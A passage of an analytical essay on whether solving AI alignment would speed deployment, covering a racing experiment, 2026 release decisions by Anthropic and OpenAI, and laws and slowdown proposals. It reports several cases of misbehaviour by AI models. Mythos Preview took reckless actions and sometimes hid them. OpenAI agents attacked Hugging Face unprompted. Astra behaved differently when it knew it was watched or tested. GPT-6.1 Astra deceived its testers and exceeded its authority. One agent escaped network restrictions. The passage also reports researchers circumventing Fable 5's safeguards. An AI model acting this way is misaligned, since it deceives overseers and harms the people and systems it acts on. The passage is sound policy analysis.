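These rules could trap the players in a race. Over nine rounds in the 60% group, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would lose the race and earn about 5.

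The table shows how often players chose Unsafe after the first round and what this implies for a winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player. The last column gives the winner's risk in the equilibrium of a simplified model, in which each player follows one of four fixed strategies.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Winner's risk of a setback | Winner's risk in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
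| 90% | 56% | 51% | 0% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 6% | 10% |

In the simplified model, cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 60% makes players switch from always choosing Safe to always choosing Unsafe. The real players chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned this comparison in advance and expected the higher risk to make players more careful.

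The researchers added the 10% group later, after players' behaviour had differed from their predictions. Players in this group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, as risk compensation predicts, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for players' backgrounds. Even if the difference is real, it hardly affected safety. If players in the 10% group had chosen Unsafe only 56% of the time, the winner's risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%. The extra Unsafe choices cancelled only about 3% of the safety gain over the 60% group.

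Players' general taste for risk did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were roughly twice as high. In the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed statistical significance. Part of the association may therefore arise because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout.

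The effect of falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the test in advance. In a simpler analysis that averaged over the players' last moves, players who were ahead, if anything, chose Unsafe slightly more often.

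Suppose an alignment solution made unsafe development less dangerous but left the prize for winning in place. If developers behaved like these players, they would race about as hard as before, and the danger would fall almost in proportion to the solution's effectiveness. A full solution would provide nearly all the safety expected of it, but a partial one would leave considerable danger because developers would still cut corners in more than half of their decisions.

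Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, such as monitoring and credible commitments to safe development. Their experiment doesn't test this advice, since every player had a rival and the same prize to win. Testing it would require another group that played alone or for a smaller prize.

### From individuals to companies and states

All of these studies are about individuals. In a company, engineers, lawyers, executives and investors may all influence a release, and they may disagree about its risks. The group could be more careful than a single driver because someone can object, or less careful because nobody feels personally responsible. A state has military rivals as well as commercial ones, and may accept dangers that no company would.

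The experiment also differs from a real AI race. Players knew the exact odds, could lose only a few pounds, and harmed nobody else when they had a setback. A real developer has to guess the odds, and a catastrophe would also harm the companies that were behind. No player saw the risk fall during a race, because each group's maximum risk was fixed from the start, so the results can't show how a developer that had held back for years would respond to a breakthrough.

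Accident records have a different limitation. Maness could estimate an offset because hundreds of races had produced many wrecks, but a catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no such record. Researchers could count near misses instead, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. But a new method might make near misses rarer while encouraging bolder deployment that made a catastrophe more likely, so the count would fall even though the risk had risen.

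## What AI companies have done when safety blocked or permitted a release

AI companies have already had to decide whether to release models whose safety was in doubt. If misalignment limits deployment, as Aschenbrenner argued, companies can be expected to hold back models that fail alignment tests and release them once they pass. If the main worry is misuse, better alignment may hardly change the release date. Only a few of these decisions have been public, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies, which may have several reasons for a delay and announce only the most flattering one.

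Models can also be late for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but late that year Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". He gave no safety reason, and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that other leading companies were also getting disappointing results from their latest models. A delay is therefore evidence about safety only if something besides its timing links it to safety.

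### Human feedback and the first chat assistants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and later made language models easier to sell. After pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model predicts how a text is likely to continue. It may reply to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this problem. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the second model would rank highly.

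Training a model this way made it a much better product. Raters preferred the answers of a small model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The alignment tax was also small. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used in pretraining. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in some of the original training data recovered most of the loss.

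OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, released it on 30 November 2022, and reported a million users within five days. It was free and ran in a web browser, so its popularity doesn't measure the value of human feedback alone.

Some people worried about AI risk came to see reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a mistake, because it made AI more profitable and might bring dangerous systems sooner. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop it at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it had not yet affected profits much, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He also thought researchers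 needed a basic method in place before they could work productively on the harder problems it leaves unsolved.

Critics, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the technique had been important to ChatGPT, which had drawn money and competitors into the field. OpenAI's own ratings partly support them, since people preferred models trained on rankings to models trained only by imitation. But a less polished assistant might still have set off the same rush a few months later. Someone would probably have developed the technique eventually, as Christiano argues, but it probably did bring the boom forward, although nobody can say by how much.

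Earlier models were not very useful to most people, and training on human feedback, an alignment technique, made them useful. No board or regulator had been withholding chat assistants until they were aligned, so an alignment advance can lead to wider use even if nobody was restricting deployment.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although rivals were rushing to release models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays this account from Bloomberg. In Carlsmith's terms, this was a success for risk evaluation,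 because the delay ended when Anthropic learned that the danger was smaller, without any advance in alignment.

A much longer restriction began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws as the main reason. The company gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Its written safety policy did not require the restriction.

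Concern about alignment also caused a delay, but a much shorter one. Anthropic held back an early version from wide internal use for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not imposed such a check before. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but also probably its greatest alignment risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains. Staff gave it more powers than they had given earlier models and checked on it less often. In a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, it took reckless steps to finish a task, and in rare cases it seemed to cover up what it had done. Anthropic had not realised how risky those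 versions were when it gave them to staff.

This is the closest thing in the record to risk compensation after an alignment improvement. The evidence is imperfect because the model was also far more capable than its predecessors, and people would probably have given a more useful assistant more freedom even if its alignment had stayed the same. Anthropic attributes the added risk mainly to the model's capabilities and the new uses they made possible.

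Commercial motives might also explain the restricted release. Willison (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that saying "our model is too dangerous to release" is a great way to generate excitement. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) calls this charge convenient for Anthropic's opponents and believes the company's leaders are sincere.

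Willison also thought the caution was justified. Maintainers of widely used software who did not work for Anthropic said they were suddenly receiving more good AI-written reports of security flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on a web browser, while the previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. A company looking only for publicity could have made the same claims with a less capable model, but it would have had more difficulty convincing the maintainers.

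Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June, nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

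The new safeguards relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request, such as one about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a general way around the safeguards and failed, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test. Approved security organisations got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with the restrictions on hacking lifted.

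Anthropic did not claim that better alignment had made the release possible. In its automated assessment, the new model showed about the same low level of misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.8. The main safety change between April and June was in protection against misuse, so the risk of misuse had probably kept the model from the public. Lower running costs may also have helped. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic still planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until the company had enough computing capacity.

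The public had the model for only three days. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't immediately and reliably check its users' nationality. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the order did not require a general shutdown.

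The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, and said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Politics may have played some part, because relations were already poor after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February in a dispute over military uses of its models.

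Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access resumed the next day after a 19-day interruption. Anthropic presents the dispute as one about misuse. A model that always did what its users intended would have been just as open to misuse, since the model gave the Amazon researchers what they asked for.

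Customers also objected to some of the safeguards. Fable 5 originally gave worse answers to some questions about AI research without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic soon changed the model to refuse such requests openly or pass them to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Protection against misuse therefore reduced the model's performance, a loss much like an alignment tax.

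### Two Astra models, two decisions

OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model for several weeks before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also stopped some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to the 80,000 Hours episode on slowing down (Rodriguez, 2026).

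Concern about misuse does not fully explain the pause. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and stricter internal controls protect against disobedient agents as well as thieves. When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. That restriction does address misuse, because it depends on who is using the model.

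OpenAI had weaker evidence of alignment. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Before the release, Britain's AI Security Institute ran the model in simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI still released the model and called it the most intelligent and aligned in the world.

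Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model was more deceptive in internal tests and more likely to exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This is the clearest case in 2026 of misalignment blocking a release.

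Jain described the problem as a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had trouble getting a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. An agent that stops to ask whether it may open a customer's email is safer but may leave the job unfinished overnight, and this lost performance is an alignment tax. OpenAI kept working on the underlying model, hoping to find the cause.

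OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by shelving the release. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), so it still had a new flagship to sell. The decision also came after weeks of bad publicity about earlier incidents and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when an unreliable new agent would have attracted a lot of attention.

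Even a company that cared only about revenue might have hesitated, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. That incentive applies only to failures customers would notice. If GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved perfectly for its users while hiding a dangerous aim, it could have passed the same tests, and neither OpenAI nor its customers would have had a reason to reject it.

In September, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past the restrictions on its network access. Eastern Eye, citing The Washington Post, reports that the pause was to last until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place. This made better alignment a condition for resuming training, although OpenAI would decide for itself when it had met that condition.

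### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and improve alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

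Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts, the company can use what its researchers have learned in the meantime.

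Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period before using a new model for AI research. If it did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A shorter restriction can therefore achieve more if it applies to the AI systems that are speeding up the research. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are all medians of very uncertain forecasts.

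The six weeks may still be useful for safety because Anthropic's alignment staff get that much more time before this run starts, even if dangerous systems arrive only a few days later. How much this helps depends on what the staff can finish by January.

Publicity is again a possible motive. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier in the largest share offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is not enough to establish why investors were buying, but it gives no sign that they expected the delay to hurt the company. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on his blog, thezvi, that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not.

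### Promises with a way out

Before these decisions, both companies had given themselves more freedom to continue when safety fell short. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Under the old policy, if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

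The new policy kept thresholds for dangerous capabilities but gave more weight to an overall judgment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular reports. If the company releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how the model changes that judgment. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its current alignment methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems, and called it alarming that the industry was moving towards such systems without stronger safety mechanisms. It still continued to develop more capable models.

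The executive's reasoning matches Gan's finding that one careful laboratory can achieve little alone. But Anthropic still restricted the release of Mythos Preview after it had withdrawn the pledge. Without the pledge, restraint depends on the company's judgment in each case, which is harder for rivals or regulators to rely on than a binding promise.

OpenAI kept its requirements but added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in 2025 that lets it relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Rodriguez sums this up as permission to cut corners when someone else does, but the clause is somewhat stricter than that. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI makes all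 of these judgments itself, though, and if the rival's protections were very weak, it could relax its own considerably and still keep them stronger.

An alignment solution with a small alignment tax would give OpenAI little reason to use the clause. Anthropic would also have found its old pledge easier to keep if it had known how to make the next model safe, because it would have had to stop much less often.

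### Which decisions a solution would have changed

The table gives a rough judgment of what would have happened if each company had already had a convincing and cheap alignment solution. It assumes that the solution made models do what their developers or users intended and had no other effect on misuse.

| Decision | Main obstacle | Likely effect of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet held for almost a week | Misuse for biological weapons | None |
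| Mythos Preview kept from the public | Misuse for hacking | Little |
| Fable 5 suspended for 19 days | A way around safeguards against misuse | Little |
| Work on GPT-6 Astra paused | Misuse for hacking, disobedient agents | A shorter pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Deception and exceeding its authority | Probably released in October |
| OpenAI's September training pause | An agent that got past network restrictions | Probably no pause |
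| Anthropic's pretraining delayed | Alignment and security | A shorter delay |

The middle rows are the least certain. Anthropic intends its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that followed its developer's intentions perfectly would be very hard to talk out of refusing. The company might then have needed fewer classifiers and released Fable 5 sooner. But a security engineer and a criminal can send the same request to check a program for flaws, and a perfectly aligned model may be unable to tell which of them is asking. Anthropic would still have had to refuse both or find out who its customers were.

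Astra's release in September was different because doubts about its alignment did not stop OpenAI. Solving alignment would probably have made the model safer without making it available much sooner, as Trammell's critic expected for developers that were hardly holding back. Where alignment did hold a company back, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, a solution would have led to more deployment.

Release dates also reflect only part of the effect. Anthropic staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom while the public still had no access to it. A solution might similarly have led companies to run more agents with less supervision inside their own networks, where outsiders would see little of the change.

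OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. A training method that made the model report its actions accurately in those tests, but left it just as likely to deceive people elsewhere, would probably have allowed the October launch.

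## What laws and proposed slowdowns would do once safety was shown

OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was not aligned well enough to release, but it could have decided otherwise. A law or treaty can take that decision away from the company. The exit condition of that law or treaty then matters, meaning what a developer or anyone else must show before the restriction ends. Most AI law in force at the end of 2026 has no exit condition because it does not restrict development or release.

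### Duties that would continue

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with a perfectly aligned model would still have to publish the same kinds of documents, though they would report lower risks. It would gain no new permission, because the law already lets developers release models without official approval.

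The documents may also reveal little about how a company actually makes decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy "for real". OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the California and EU rules, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). An alignment breakthrough could therefore change a company's internal policy substantially with little change to its legal filings.

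New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that wording, proof of alignment might have made an otherwise illegal release legal. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final law is closer to California's. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

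The duties in the European Union's AI Act depend more on risk. Companies that supply general-purpose models must usually document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, however safe the models are. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer can argue that a model above that threshold doesn't belong in the category because of its specific characteristics, and the European Commission decides. A very capable aligned model would probably stay in the category, which is based mainly on how capable a model is and how widely people use it.

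The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to an exit condition. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They have to consider at least four risks: weapons such as pathogens, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Good evidence of alignment could settle whether the risk of loss of control is acceptable. It would do much less to settle the other three, because they can all come from misuse.

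The code also relaxes some requirements for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. For example, the company can skip independent outside evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant capability tests. The exemption therefore suits a cheaper version of an earlier model, but a developer that used an alignment breakthrough to build a safer and more capable model would not get it.

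In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would instead have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage if state-approved private organisations certified their AI models. Proof of alignment would then have been worth money even though no law prevented the model's release. Amodei opposes this kind of bargain, arguing in a passage thezvi quotes with approval that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care.

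### How a solution could become compulsory

An alignment solution might also create a new duty without a new law. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, and companies that sign the code promise to keep their whole safety framework up to that standard. The state of the art changes as researchers learn more.

Suppose that in March, researchers publish a training method that almost eliminates deception and uses 2% more computing power, and by autumn most large developers have adopted it. A company that still trains without it would have trouble persuading the Commission that its framework is state of the art, even though the law has not changed. SB 53 would put less pressure on the company, because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate standards and the industry's agreed best practices, which leaves them more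 room to explain why they do something else.

Courts could have a similar effect through the duty of reasonable care. In 1928, two tugboats without working radios lost their coal barges in a gale that radio weather reports had forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but in 1932 an American appeals court still held the tugs' owners responsible, because a radio was cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer that had skipped a cheap and proven alignment method would have a weak defense if its AI agents later caused damage.

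This works best when the method is public and the alignment tax is small. If one company keeps the method secret, nobody can expect its rivals to use it. If the method doubles the cost of training, a court or regulator may accept a less effective alternative. But if every developer feels obliged to adopt a method that people wrongly trust, all of their models may share the same hidden flaw, leaving no unaffected model to help detect it.

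### Checks that cannot block a release

American federal policy relied on voluntary checks in late 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies are meant to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

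An alignment solution would make these audits easier to pass, especially the part about keeping models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord doesn't limit capability or speed, so there would be no such limits to lift. The lack of limits led Gan to doubt that the accord would slow the race. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could report good alignment based on quite different evidence, at least until the signatories agree on standards at their regular meetings.

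A compulsory test can be just as weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, whether it was aligned or dangerous. The test would inform the public, but only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish it.

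### What the proposed slowdowns would require

Proposals to slow or stop AI development contain real restrictions, and their exit conditions differ widely. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that greatly surpasses people. A month later, researchers published a draft international agreement that would prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 of them signed, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan, two policy researchers at the Institute for Progress. AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause.

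| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Effect of a full and credible alignment solution |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Meets the scientific condition only |
| Draft international agreement | Superintelligence can be developed safely | Probably ends it, if the member states agree on the evidence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None stated, since it asks only for the means to slow down | Makes those means less necessary |
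| AI 2040's Plan A | A pause of a couple of years, then progress under safety rules | Could shorten the pause and speed up what follows |
| Casar and Sanders bill | Nothing, because the ban is permanent | None, unless Congress changes the law |

Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the proposed ban would stay if most people still didn't want superintelligence, even after every alignment researcher had accepted a method. People might reasonably refuse because they feared for their jobs or distrusted the companies, and a technical proof of safety would not address those concerns. The statement also doesn't specify who would measure scientific consensus on safety. A few well-known dissenters might be enough to prevent a broad consensus, especially on a question that ordinary experiments can't settle.

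The employees' letter is much less restrictive. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Fist and Khan read the letter as a request for the option to slow down, which makes sense only if automating AI research is both close and dangerous. A credible alignment solution would weaken the argument that it is dangerous. The tools might still be useful, because governments might want to slow AI for other reasons or might later lose confidence in the solution.

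In a second article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a condition for using the option. The government would specify thresholds at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. Better alignment would make the same degree of automation less dangerous, so a government that applied the principle consistently would raise the thresholds. Fist and colleagues also want policies that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. Such policies would be easier to leave in place after a breakthrough.

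Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes Plan A, a fixed pause of a couple of years during which the industry would build the "scaffolding" for safe development. The article calls the political cooperation this requires something of a fairy tale. Under the plan, AI already available would keep the economy growing quickly during the pause, which would reduce the economic harm of waiting. Even if an alignment breakthrough came in the first month, each government would still need to verify that the other was using the method.

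At the other extreme, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". After an alignment breakthrough, a developer could argue that its aligned system was controllable and therefore legal under a ban worded that way. A ban on systems that exceed human abilities would still apply, whether or not they were aligned.

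### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes principles for a law that would cover only the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
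- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed third party would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would have to accept the evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, on the model of bank supervision.
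- **A limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, though staff could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Pacing is the only measure with an exit condition that solving alignment could largely satisfy. Developers would have to stop at a threshold unless they had a proven alignment method. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, although he gives no figures for the thresholds. Solving alignment would also make testing easier, mainly for loss of control and much less for misuse.

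Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would continue after a solution, with good reason, since someone has to check that each company uses the method and that it still works on the next model. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would have much effect in any case, because a company could write one that met the requirements and revealed little. He also points out that the major laboratories already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

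The waiting period, by contrast, would apply even to a model that seemed perfectly aligned. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The delay gives human researchers time to study each new model before it influences the next one. If every model in such a chain improved enough to trigger the rule, a 60-day wait would allow at most six new models a year, and a 90-day wait four, even if training took no time. Anthropic's own 14-day trial would allow 26.

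As Amodei describes the wait, an agency could lengthen it but apparently not shorten it. That may be too rigid if researchers eventually find a way to verify alignment in a day. But if the alignment method fails on a later model, an AI system that can quietly influence that model's training would be best placed to hide the failure. A fixed wait of two or three months seems short enough to accept until people have seen the method work on several generations of models.

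### A limit that rises but does not disappear

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposal, argues for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. These limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grew and as people themselves became more capable. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

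Under this plan, a full alignment solution would raise the limit but not remove it. OpenAI's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This probably means that people would no longer understand their own choices well enough to direct the system, even if it always did what they intended and accepted correction. Similarly, an adviser far more intelligent than a minister would in effect make the minister's decisions, even if the minister formally approved every plan.

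OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing. A model might fail if nobody could follow its work, even if its developer had strong theoretical reasons to think it was aligned, and a model with mediocre alignment but very transparent reasoning might do better. This makes sense as a first requirement because people can check monitorability more directly than a model's aims.

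OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between laboratories. It also doesn't capture the gains models get from reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

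According to the same article, the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI's relies on agreement between laboratories, while Amodei's relies on the law. OpenAI's plan does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. If a developer claimed to have solved alignment, the claim would go to a regulator under Amodei's plan, but OpenAI's plan does not make clear who would have to accept it.

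### Safety cases or fixed limits

Amodei and OpenAI both want restrictions that loosen when developers show evidence of safety. The alternative is a limit that stays fixed regardless of such evidence. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares the two approaches, but its conclusions are tentative because the team reached them in less than a week.

The fixed limits would control how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% to make its models more capable. Since safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, the company would have to publish most of its safety work. It would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, since it would be paying for research that its rivals could also use. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share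 of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

Another fixed rule would allow companies to use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period would allow barely more than one step of self-improvement a year. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule because, if they are right, it will slow progress very little. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. A credible alignment solution would remove that reason for the rule, but companies would still have to wait.

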